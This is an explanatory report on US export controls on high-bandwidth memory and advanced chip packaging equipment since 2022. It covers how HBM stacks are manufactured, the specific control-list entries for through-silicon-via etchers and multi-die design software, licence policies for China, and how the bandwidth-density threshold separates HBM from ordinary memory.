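# Export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging equipment since 2022

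## How stacked memory is made and how export controls work

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies with wires running vertically through them. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry cut from a wafer. Nearly every data-centre AI chip has stacks of HBM mounted beside its processor. Advanced packaging is the work of joining dies so densely that they act as one chip, and HBM requires it both to build the stack and to attach the stack to the processor. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI processors and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to HBM and some of the tools for making it. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have their own export control lists, which cover parts of the same supply chain.

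### Why AI chips need HBM

A processor can only calculate on data that has reached it. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces the term "memory wall" to William Wulf and Sally McKee, who pointed out in 1994 that processor speed was growing much faster than memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second. HBM addresses this mostly by sending data over more lines at once. *HBM Package Interconnection Pseudo All-Channel Signal Integrity Simulation* compares HBM3, a 2022 standard, with DDR5, the conventional DRAM standard of the same period. Each pin carries 6.4 gigabits per second in both, but HBM3 has 1,024 data lines to DDR5's 64, which gives it up to 16 times the bandwidth. That many lines are practical only over very short distances, so the memory has to sit right next to the processor. HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has 2,048 lines and delivers about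 2 terabytes per second per stack, according to the SK hynix figures in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

HBM also makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites the estimate in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

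Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix of South Korea 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, also of South Korea, 33%, and Micron of the United States 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate on regional Korean export statistics, not company accounts.

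ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, had 9% of the overall DRAM market by revenue in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), but it is much further behind in HBM. In February 2026, AI Frontiers put the three leaders' share of HBM wafer production at 97% and described CXMT's product as comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016.

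### From wafer to finished package

Production starts with the front-end steps, in which lithography, deposition and etching machines build memory circuits on an ordinary DRAM wafer. The maker also needs a second kind of wafer for the base die, which sits at the bottom of the stack and routes signals in and out. Memory companies used to make base dies on their own DRAM lines. Zakaria (2025) explains in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that for HBM4, SK hynix and Samsung switched to the logic processes used to make processors, while Micron stayed with DRAM and got a slower part.

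The next step is to make the through-silicon vias (TSVs), the metal-filled holes that carry signals from die to die. Zakaria gives their current size as 3 to 5 micrometres across and less than 100 deep. An HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 of them. A deep reactive ion etcher cuts the holes, usually by the Bosch process, which alternates plasma etching with a protective coating on the walls so that the hole goes straight down. A vapour deposition tool then lines the hole with silicon dioxide to insulate it, and an electroplating tool adds the copper. *Development of silicon interposer* (2022) describes the same sequence for a photodetector, so the tools are not specific to memory.

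Sources disagree about whether forming through-silicon vias (TSVs) is a front-end process or part of packaging. Zakaria calls it front-end because it happens on the DRAM wafer before the wafer is thinned or cut. CSIS classes TSVs as a type of advanced packaging. A rule that applied to "packaging equipment" as a class would have to specify whether it covered the tools used to form TSVs.

*Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes the next steps for a small HBM-type test stack. The researchers first grew copper pillars with tin-silver solder caps on the wafers. The pillars were 20 micrometres wide and spaced 40 micrometres apart, centre to centre. The researchers then glued each wafer face down to a rigid carrier and thinned it to 50 micrometres. A wafer this thin needs the carrier because it breaks easily, as *Research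 of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass* explains. A temporary bonder attaches the wafer to the carrier, and a wafer grinder thins it.

The wafers have to be thinned drastically because an entire HBM4 stack must fit within about 775 micrometres, the thickness of one standard 300-millimetre wafer. With sixteen memory dies and a base die, that leaves about 45 micrometres per layer, including the joint.

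Thinning also exposes the lower ends of the TSVs, which are initially buried in silicon. In the usual TSV reveal, the grinder stops just short of the copper, and a dry etcher removes silicon until the via ends stick out. A deposition tool then covers the surface with insulator, and a chemical mechanical polisher removes enough of it to expose the copper. Plating equipment adds pads to receive the solder of the next die. A debonder then takes the wafer off its carrier, and a dicing machine (a saw, a laser or a plasma etcher) cuts it into dies.

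Of the three ways to stack memory dies, Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with a non-conductive film. A thermocompression bonder places one die at a time and joins it with heat and pressure, while the film fills the gap around the solder. SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill. The dies are first put in position, then an oven melts all the solder joints at once, and a moulding machine injects a liquid compound that hardens between the layers.

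Sources disagree about the trade-off between the film method and mass reflow. ServeTheHome's live coverage of an SK hynix talk in August 2026 credits the film method with lower thermal resistance and mass reflow with better handling of warped dies. Zakaria says the opposite on both points. Zakaria is probably right about heat, at least, because a glossary note from SK hynix describes mass reflow as better at removing it. The note also credits the "advanced" version of mass reflow with improved control of warpage.

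Hybrid bonding, the third method, uses no solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) sets out the order of work:

1. A polisher flattens surfaces in which copper pads sit within an insulator, typically silicon oxide.
2. A plasma tool activates the cleaned surfaces.
3. A hybrid bonder aligns them to within a micrometre and brings them together, and the insulator sticks at once, weakly.
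4. A furnace strengthens that bond and fuses the copper.

HBM generations up to HBM3E have mostly used solder bumps to connect their dies. SK hynix presents hybrid bonding as the way to stack 20 or more dies, because removing the bumps and the filled gaps between dies saves height and lets heat out. *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* (Do, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports that height differences as small as several to several tens of nanometres can affect the hybrid bond.

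After the dies are stacked, a moulding press encloses them in epoxy, unless the underfill step has already done so. X-ray microscopes can reveal voids and misaligned joints without cutting the stack open. The memory maker also tests each stack electrically before shipping it, because a defective one would waste the expensive parts packaged with it.

A separate packaging company usually does the last step. It bonds the processor and several HBM stacks side by side onto an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring and its own TSVs, then mounts the assembly on a substrate. The main version of this process is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Before this step, HBM is a separate product with its own price and shipping papers, so a government can restrict it separately from the processor.

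### What an entry on a control list contains

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, HBM stacks are in 3A090.c.

A control list entry begins with a description of the item. The HBM entry covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated by dividing bandwidth in gigabytes per second by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. An exporter can calculate this from a data sheet, and the description does not depend on who the parties are or what the memory is for.

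Each item on the list also has a reason for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation, which determines which destinations need a licence. An item listed only for anti-terrorism reasons (an AT-only item) needs no licence for China for that reason. HBM is controlled for regional stability. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the federal regulations that applies this control, requires a licence for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from third countries and transfers between companies inside China.

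Under the licence policy for HBM, officials start from a presumption of approval if the recipient in China has neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. They start from a presumption of denial for everyone else. A Korean company's factory in China can therefore benefit from the presumption of approval, while a Chinese company seeking the same stack cannot.

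Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which few can expect to do. CSIS treats the HBM rule as effectively a prohibition. In a case-by-case review, officials consider the particular goods, buyer and use without that presumption. The June 2026 text of the same regulation allowed case-by-case review for some AI processors for China. These had to be below set limits on processing performance and on total DRAM bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second), and the applicant had to supply extra information. Processors above the limits faced a presumption of denial. Both groups needed a licence, so an account that says only that a country "controls" them can hide this difference.

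### How US rules reach foreign goods and particular buyers

South Korean companies make most HBM, so a US control list would have little effect if it applied only inside the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies US law to everything in the United States and to all US-origin goods wherever they are. Two other rules deal with foreign-made goods.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product generally falls under US law when controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Certain listed chip-making tools going to China have no such allowance, so a single listed US-origin chip inside one brings it under US law unless an exclusion applies.

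The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to foreign-made goods based on how they were made. It covers specified goods that are the immediate product of specified US technology or software, and the output of factories whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology or software. SK hynix and Samsung make their memory with US machines, so their HBM needs a US licence for China even when it ships from Korea. In December 2024 BIS extended this approach to chip-making tools that merely contain a chip made with US equipment. CSIS thought this could conceivably cover every chip-making tool made anywhere in the world, although the rule exempts some countries.

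The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, often even for goods that could otherwise go to China without one. Footnotes beside some names apply broader versions of the foreign direct product rule. How far a listing extends into a corporate group is unsettled. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have extended listings to affiliates, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027.

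A licence requirement can attach to an item or to its use. A listed tool needs a licence for China whoever buys it. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. For example, a wafer grinder that appears on no list may go to a maker of car chips without a licence but need one for a plant making advanced DRAM. BIS still uses end-use controls for new problems. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026 that requires a licence for advanced computing items when they go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The weakness of end-use controls is that the exporter has to know the use. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had obtained US equipment through shell companies that deceived the sellers.

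### Denying an item and keeping track of it

An export control is meant to keep an item from someone, whereas a treaty on AI may only require knowing how many of the items exist and where they are. These aims overlap, but the definition of the item has to meet different requirements for each.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and only two include export controls on chip-making equipment. Their own scheme combines tracking with export controls. It follows each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored site, and applies a presumption of denial to transfers outside the system. They think this is feasible partly because few companies make HBM. They count three, omitting CXMT, which a treaty that included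 China would have to cover. They also suggest that tracking manufacturing equipment alongside the chips would help if smaller, hidden factories became practical.

A definition used to deny sales has to be fairly narrow, since every harmless machine it covers means a lost sale or a wait for a licence. A register can be broader, because registering a harmless machine involves only some paperwork and perhaps a visit, but it has to cover machines that never cross a border. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a TSV etcher that can make holes down to 1 micrometre across, well below the size Zakaria gives for current HBM. A sale from AMEC to CXMT would be domestic, so no export licensing office would be notified. Treaty drafters also cannot assume that the existing lists name every tool that matters. Zakaria found in 2025 that US controls covered etchers for TSVs but left out the bonders that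 stack the dies.

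## Packaging tools in the US equipment lists, 2022 to 2024

The chip-making equipment that BIS added to its control list in October 2022 and October 2023 was for building circuits on a wafer. BIS added no packaging tools until December 2024, when it listed two kinds of etcher for through-silicon vias (TSVs) and one kind of design software. Some die bonders and wafer-thinning machines were already on the list, but only under anti-terrorism (AT) controls, which normally allow export to China without a licence.

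### Wafer fabrication tools, 2022 and 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced equipment entry 3B090 in October 2022. The entry covered deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer. *Annex a ECCN categories*, a copy of the text from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, lists three kinds first: machines that plate cobalt, machines that fill gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void larger than 3 nanometres, and machines that make a metal contact inside one chamber. All eleven items in the entry dealt with the metal in transistors or in the contacts and wires just above them.

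Packaging also needs deposition and plating tools, but for other materials and much larger features. A tool for plating TSVs deposits copper in holes several micrometres wide, whereas the plating item in 3B090 applied only to cobalt.

A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) removed 3B090 and moved all but one of its items into 3B001, the older entry for chip-making equipment. BIS expected the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on a common list of dual-use goods, to adopt the new controls eventually, and it thought using existing entry numbers would help companies around the world comply. BIS also added many more tool types to 3B001 and put inspection tools for EUV masks in 3B002, the entry for test equipment. The most advanced lithography machines use EUV (extreme ultraviolet) light to print circuits.

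| Tool type | What the October 2023 additions covered | Purpose in wafer fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | Growth of silicon and silicon-germanium layers in very clean chambers | Growing crystal layers for transistors |
| Etching | Removal of silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon; finely controlled vertical etching | Shaping three-dimensional transistors |
| Deposition | Films of cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium, molybdenum and insulators | Making contacts, wires and the insulation between them |
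| Lithography | Deep ultraviolet scanners that align successive patterns to within 2.4 nanometres | Printing circuit patterns |
| EUV supplies | Tools for coating masks and handling light-sensitive resist; protective mask covers; mask inspection | Printing the smallest patterns |
| Annealing | Reflow of copper, cobalt or tungsten in a vacuum | Removing voids from contacts and wires |
| Cleaning | Removal of residue and oxide; single-wafer wet cleaning | Removing particles that could short a circuit |

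BIS determined that, with limited exceptions, chipmakers used the added tools only for advanced logic chips. By this it meant chips with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the wafer surface, or chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. It tried to keep tools for older chips off the list by replacing "capable of" with "designed for" in several entries, because many older machines can do more than their owners use them for. It also dropped the one 3B090 item that it did not move, a tool for putting thin cobalt layers on wires, after a commenter pointed out that factories had long used such tools to make 65-nanometre chips.

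BIS's description of the new entries and its replies to 63 topics of public comment do not explain why packaging tools are missing. The most likely reason is that BIS selected tools used exclusively for advanced chips, and a grinder or die bonder can work on chips of any generation. BIS took a similar view in the end-use rules it revised at the same time, which exempt packaging steps that do not change a chip's technology level.

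BIS addressed one machine used in both packaging and wafer fabrication, the chemical mechanical polisher. It wrote that the entry for single-wafer wet cleaning was not intended to cover planarization equipment, even if the equipment also cleans and dries the wafer. The entry therefore excludes the polishers that HBM makers use in TSV reveal and hybrid bonding.

BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added several more semiconductor entries that September, including 3B903, which covers scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips.

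### Bonders and thinning machines in 3B991

The older entry 3B991 covers a long list of chip-making equipment that falls outside the stricter entries. BIS confirmed in 2023 that items in it "remain uncontrolled to China generally", although a particular use or buyer can still trigger a licence requirement. Parts of the text are very old. One note exempts certain mask-making machines on the market before 1 January 1980, and one of the lithography thresholds is a pattern size of 2.5 micrometres.

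The section on assembling integrated circuits describes three kinds of machine. The first is a computer-controlled die bonder that meets all of these conditions:

- its maker specially designed it for hybrid integrated circuits;
- its stage can travel more than 37.5 by 37.5 millimetres;
- it places dies with an accuracy finer than 10 micrometres.

A hybrid integrated circuit is an older term for dies and other components wired together as one unit, and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. The second kind of machine makes several bonds in a single operation, and the examples in the text are beam lead bonders, chip carrier bonders and tape bonders. The third seals heated caps onto ceramic packages at a rate of at least one package a minute.

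A modern thermocompression bonder for HBM should easily meet the accuracy condition. In the HBM-type test stack described earlier, the copper pillars were 20 micrometres wide, so an error of 10 micrometres would shift a die by half a pillar's width. It is less clear whether a machine for stacking memory dies counts as specially designed for hybrid integrated circuits. The wording on multiple bonds seems a better fit, since a thermocompression bonder joins all the pillars under a die at once, but its examples come from much older packaging methods.

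The thinning item fits HBM production more closely. It covers equipment specially designed for processing the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and then separating them. HBM makers thin wafers to about half that, so a machine that grinds them and cuts them into dies would match the description. Another part of the item covers equipment for making a wafer's working surface very flat, but a note excludes machines that lap or polish only one side.

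Test equipment has a separate AT-only entry, 3B992. It includes wafer probers, which make electrical contact with the dies, and fast testers for integrated circuits. A note to the tester item excludes testers specially designed for memories, so that item does not cover a dedicated HBM tester.

TSV etchers were probably AT-only items as well until December 2024. 3B991 covers computer-controlled machines for vertical dry etching if they have certain kinds of endpoint detection, work at low pressure or load wafers automatically through a vacuum lock. 3B001 had more general controls on vertical plasma etching until 2015, when the United States removed them because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply the machines.

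### Etchers for through-silicon vias

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with the new equipment entries by 31 December. The rule also added HBM to the control list, because Chinese AI chips depended on imported stacks. A Chinese company that wanted to replace those imports would have to make its own through-silicon vias, and two new paragraphs of 3B001 cover etchers for making them.

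Paragraph 3B001.c.4 covers machines designed to etch the holes, provided they have a silicon etch rate above 7 micrometres per minute, a variation in etch depth across the wafer of 2% or less, and an aspect ratio of at least 10:1.

The aspect ratio is the depth of a hole divided by its width. A narrow, deep hole is harder to etch because gas has to reach the bottom and reaction products have to get out while the walls stay straight. BIS chose 10:1 because it believes this ratio describes the TSVs in advanced packaging but not those in older processes.

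HBM vias are fairly close to that threshold. At the widths Zakaria gives, 3 to 5 micrometres, a ratio of 10:1 means a depth of 30 to 50 micrometres. An HBM4 die has to be about 45 micrometres thick or less, so the narrower vias are well above the threshold and the widest may not reach it. However, the control depends on what the machine can do, so an etcher that can make 10:1 holes is still covered if its owner uses it for shallower ones.

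The etch rate determines how many wafers a machine can process. At 7 micrometres per minute, etching a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes, and a machine half as fast would need about fourteen. A factory could make up the difference by buying more machines, but that would cost more and take up more floor space.

Uniform depth matters because the factory later thins the wafer from behind to expose the vias. Shallower vias appear later than deeper ones, and any that stay buried cannot connect to the next die. On a 50-micrometre hole, a variation of 2% is 1 micrometre. BIS says the rate and uniformity conditions reflect the throughput and yield that high-volume manufacturing needs. c.4 covers only machines that meet all three conditions, so it excludes a slow etcher that makes excellent holes, though such a machine could still support research or a small production line.

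Paragraph 3B001.c.3 covers the dry etcher that factories use for TSV reveal after grinding. BIS describes it as equipment for packaging a chip that contains TSVs and gives HBM as the example. This paragraph has no numerical thresholds. It applies to machines for vertical dry etching that have four features:

1. Two or more independent radio-frequency power sources. These create and direct the plasma that does the etching.
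2. Two or more independent gas sources.
3. "Process uniformity tuning", which the text defines as compensating for differences in wafer thickness left by grinding.
4. Endpoint detection for TSV reveal, which tells the machine when to stop.

BIS explains only the last two features, uniformity tuning and endpoint detection. Grinding never leaves a wafer perfectly even. Suppose the silicon over the vias is 2 micrometres thicker at the edge than in the centre. An etcher that removed silicon at the same speed everywhere would expose the central vias first, and they would stick out too far by the time it exposed those at the edge. A machine with uniformity tuning can etch the edge faster. Endpoint detection lets it remove a precise thickness from each wafer without relying on a fixed time. According to BIS, manufacturers need both features to achieve high volume and high yield.

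The separate power and gas sources probably serve the same purpose. If an operator can adjust the plasma near the edge without changing it in the centre, the machine can correct for the shape of the incoming wafer.

### Who needs a licence for a TSV etcher

The tools in both paragraphs require a license when destined for China, Macau or the other countries in Country Group D:5. The requirement also covers specially designed components and accessories, and related entries cover the software and technology for developing or producing the tools.

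If the etcher is going to a plant that makes advanced-node chips, the licence application comes under the policy for end-use controls, which starts from a presumption of denial for most Chinese companies. In 2023, BIS described two situations in which it would presume approval. The first was a buyer headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, provided that no company from a D:5 country or Macau held a majority stake. The second was the existence of a foreign-made tool that did the same job and was not subject to US export rules. This could matter for TSV etchers because AMEC of China advertises one, though whether US rules cover it would depend on its parts and how AMEC makes them.

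If no end-use or end-user rule applies, officials review the application case by case. A Chinese packaging company that wanted a TSV etcher for camera sensors, for example, might qualify for this review, but it would still have to apply and wait.

In December 2024, the US extended the foreign direct product rule to tools that contain a chip made with US equipment. The extension covers both kinds of etcher but exempts shipments from a set of named countries and from countries with equivalent controls, unless the exporter belongs to a group headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. When an etcher ships from an exempt country, whether the seller needs permission depends on that country's own control list.

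BIS also added c.4, but not c.3, to a temporary general licence for toolmakers from the United States and allied countries. The licence lets these toolmakers keep sending listed items to suppliers in China that make parts or equipment for them, while the toolmakers look for suppliers elsewhere. The December 2024 rule set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

### Software for designing multi-chip packages

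The third packaging item, entry 3D992.b, covers electronic design software for combining several dies in one integrated circuit, if the software offers floor planning and either co-design or co-simulation of the dies and their package.

Floor planning means deciding where each die goes. In an AI chip, the designer has to fit the processor and its HBM stacks onto the interposer, with short paths for more than a thousand data lines per stack. Moving a stack changes the length and spacing of those lines, and lines that run close together can disturb each other's signals. Co-simulation lets the designer test the dies and package together before manufacture. Without it, a fault in the package might appear only after the company had paid for working dies and joined them.

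BIS's explanation is narrower than the entry. BIS says the software must support complex three-dimensional floor plans and run advanced simulations that detect signal degradation and electromagnetic interference. The entry requires neither, so read literally, it also covers a simpler program that arranges dies side by side and lets engineers design the package at the same time. An exporter would have to classify a program by the text of the entry, since that is what has legal force.

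Unlike an etcher, software may require the supplier's permission for continued use. The December 2024 rule clarified that a licence key, including one that renews an existing subscription, has the same classification as the software it unlocks. A Chinese chip designer that already had a program covered by 3D992.b would need a US export licence for the next renewal key, unless an earlier export licence still covered it.

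### How BIS sorted tools into 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994

In December 2024 BIS divided its equipment controls by how much makers of older chips also use each tool. It kept 3B001 for tools it considered exclusive to advanced-node chips or specifically designed for them. It created two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994, for tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older production. BIS decided that these tools did not justify a China-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial.

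The requirements for 3B993 and 3B994 depend much more on the buyer. For example, they apply to many sales to organisations marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, a label BIS gives to companies it links to China's production of advanced-node chips. For foreign-made tools, 3B993 is stricter than 3B994. A company headquartered in one of the exempt countries that ships from a factory in a third country to a Footnote 5 buyer may need a US licence for a 3B993 tool but not for a 3B994 tool. A note also limits 3B994 to equipment for volume production, such as machines that accept standard wafer carriers, which excludes many laboratory tools.

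BIS moved seven kinds of tool, including some annealing and cleaning equipment, from 3B001 to the less strict 3B993. It divided other kinds between the two entries by technical thresholds. Deep ultraviolet scanners that align patterns to within 1.5 nanometres stayed in 3B001, while those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres went to 3B993. For machines that deposit the insulator in DRAM capacitors, 3B001 starts at an aspect ratio above 200:1 and 3B993 above 50:1, each with its own requirement for the insulator.

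The TSV etchers do not fit this scheme neatly, because TSVs have little to do with transistor size. BIS still put them in 3B001, and said that c.4's placement there reflected a destination-based licence requirement. It relied on the 10:1 ratio to exclude etchers for older packages. It could have divided bonders in a similar way, perhaps by placement accuracy, and put the less precise ones in 3B994. But it put no bonders or grinders in any of the three entries, and its account of the new controls does not discuss them.

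The rule added 24 tool types, counting each new kind of ion implanter and overlay-measuring machine separately and excluding tools that BIS only moved from one entry to another.

| New tool types, December 2024 | 3B001 | 3B993 | 3B994 | For packaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Etching | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Deposition | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lithography | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reshaping of EUV patterns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
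| Cleaning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ion implantation and plasma doping | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Annealing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection and measurement | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **11** | **4** | **2** |

Of the new entries, only the two TSV etchers are for packaging. Four others, which BIS tied to memory production, affect HBM through the memory dies inside it: an etcher for DRAM capacitors, two kinds of machine for depositing capacitor insulators, and a tool for depositing molybdenum or ruthenium in advanced memory chips. The capacitor etcher makes holes less than 40 nanometres wide with an aspect ratio above 30:1. A TSV is roughly a hundred times wider, so BIS needed a separate description for the machines that make it.

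### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The next major rule dealt more with processors than with tools. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that January, added checks on advanced chips and was meant to help foundries and packaging companies comply. The rule also amended the control list, but its stated purpose did not include new controls on packaging equipment.

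The milder tier has changed slightly since December 2024. The heading of 3B994 originally mentioned only equipment, but by July 2026 it also covered specially designed components and accessories, according to the online copy in *Classification Details*. The heading of 3B991 still began with the December 2024 wording in *Group A*, a copy of the list from June 2026. Under that wording, the entry covers equipment that 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994 do not.

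## The US control on HBM stacks

The December 2024 rule that added TSV etchers to the US control list also added HBM, as entry 3A090.c. Earlier rules had restricted AI processors but mostly left Chinese companies free to buy memory for their own processors. CSIS reported that Huawei was buying its HBM from the three leading producers, most notably Samsung. BIS gave exporters until 31 December 2024 to comply with the new entry, so buyers in China had a few more weeks to stock up.

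### How the definition works

The entry applies to HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²)

BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack, which would have been simpler, because a chip designer could have met a per-stack limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. According to AnandTech's *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips*, SK hynix's first-generation stack delivered 128 GB/s from about 40 square millimetres (5.48 by 7.29 millimetres), and its HBM2 stack delivered 256 GB/s from about 92 square millimetres. A limit of 200 GB/s per stack would have covered only the HBM2 stack, even though two first-generation stacks side by side deliver the same 256 GB/s in slightly less space.

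Density leaves out capacity, the amount of data a stack can hold, although BIS justified the control partly by the amount of memory that AI processors need. The early HBM2 stacks in AnandTech's comparison held 4 gigabytes each. AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance* describes a later version of the standard that allowed twelve layers and 24 gigabytes per stack. A 4-gigabyte stack and a 24-gigabyte stack with the same bandwidth and footprint would have the same density.

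The formula uses the area of the stack or, if the stack is inside a package, the area of the package. HBM normally leaves the factory as a bare stack, so the exporter normally uses the stack's area. SK hynix's *An In-Depth Study of HBM* contrasts this with graphics and conventional memory, which comes in a package that a manufacturer can solder to a circuit board. For a graphics memory chip, the exporter uses the area of the package, which is larger than the silicon inside, and this widens the gap between the formula's results for HBM and for other memory.

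The technical note to the entry covers any DRAM chip above the threshold, whether or not it conforms to the HBM standards written by JEDEC, an industry body. Those standards would have been a poor basis for a control because JEDEC revises them. The original HBM2 standard allowed 256 GB/s per stack, and a revision raised this to 307. A further revision, which AnandTech covered in *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps*, raised the speed of each data line to 3.2 gigabits per second, or about 410 GB/s across 1,024 lines. On SK hynix's HBM2 footprint, the density allowed by this one standard would range from 2.8 to 4.5 GB/s per square millimeter. A manufacturer could also make a stack that departed slightly from the standard and sell it under another name.

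The definition mentions neither TSVs nor bonding. A future DRAM chip that reached the threshold without being stacked would probably be covered as well.

### HBM and graphics memory compared

GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, is a useful test of whether the threshold separates HBM from ordinary fast memory. Micron's product flyer lists a GDDR6 chip with 32 data lines, each carrying up to 16 gigabits per second, for a total of up to 64 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The package measures 14 by 12 millimetres, so its bandwidth density is at most about 0.38 GB/s per square millimetre.

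For HBM2 the calculation is 256 ÷ 92, which gives 2.8.

Bandwidth density is harder to work out for the newer generations because their makers seldom publish the size of a stack. In *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, The Next Platform complained that it did not know which areas BIS had used, and estimated 100 to 125 square millimetres for the dies in a stack. Bandwidth figures are easier to find. Mujtaba's *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 High Bandwidth Memory Standard* gives 819 GB/s for HBM3, and Micron's product brief gives more than 1,200 GB/s for HBM3E. The table applies The Next Platform's estimate to HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E, and SK hynix's dimensions to the older stacks.

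| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GDDR6 | 64 | 168 | 0.38 | Below 2 |
| HBM2, original speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Between 2 and 3.3 |
| HBM, first generation | 128 | 40 | 3.2 | Between 2 and 3.3 |
| HBM2, 307 GB/s version | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | Just above 3.3 |
| HBM2E | 410 | 100–125 | 3.28–4.1 | Probably above 3.3 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 100–125 | 6.6–8.2 | Above 3.3 |
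| HBM3E | 1,200 | 100–125 | 9.6–12 | Above 3.3 |

The uncertainty about area does not affect whether HBM3 and HBM3E exceed the threshold of 2. An HBM3 stack would have to cover about 410 square millimetres, more than four times the area of an HBM2 stack, to fall to that density. BIS wrote in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production was above the threshold. Ordinary memory is well below it. A GDDR6 chip, for example, would need data lines about five times as fast to reach it.

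Small differences in stack area matter much more at the second threshold, 3.3, which is the ceiling for License Exception HBM. The exception lets companies ship some older stacks without applying for a licence. The 307 GB/s version of HBM2 is above the ceiling if the stack measures 92 square millimetres but just below it at 94. According to AnandTech, JEDEC also loosened its rules on the dimensions of HBM2 stacks, so two makers' versions of the same product could be on different sides of the ceiling. HBM2E's status is similarly uncertain at the top of the estimated range of areas, although according to CSIS, The Next Platform's analysis put HBM2E among the prohibited products.

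The country-wide control begins at a memory bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, not at 3.3 as CSIS describes it. An HBM2 stack needs a licence or an exception to go to China, and the exception has conditions. The difference matters less in practice, since officials told CSIS that they intended HBM2 to remain available to China with strict checks on the user and the use. HBM2 dates from 2016, and four of the original stacks give a processor about 1 terabyte per second, compared with at least 4.8 for four HBM3E stacks. AI Frontiers argues that a processor with older HBM is an inferior product however fast its own circuits are.

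### Why the control applies to Korean-made HBM

BIS introduced the advanced computing foreign direct product rule for processors in October 2022. The rule also brings HBM made in South Korea under US law if the stacks exceed the density threshold in 3A090.c and companies use US technology or equipment to make them.

Even a stack designed entirely in Korea falls under the rule, because SK hynix and Samsung use American machines to make the dies. Any large memory maker would find it hard to avoid using such machines. In the same 2024 rule, BIS wrote that US tools were so common in chip factories that one could presume any integrated circuit had passed through at least one of them. BIS was justifying its new rules on chip-making tools, but the point applies equally to the dies in an HBM stack.

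The rule also has a destination test, which shipments to any country now meet. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for licensing AI chips around the world, extended the foreign direct product rule to all destinations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the plan but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the worldwide scope. US law therefore covers a Korean-made stack whether it goes to China, Taiwan or the United States, though this does not mean that each shipment needs a licence.

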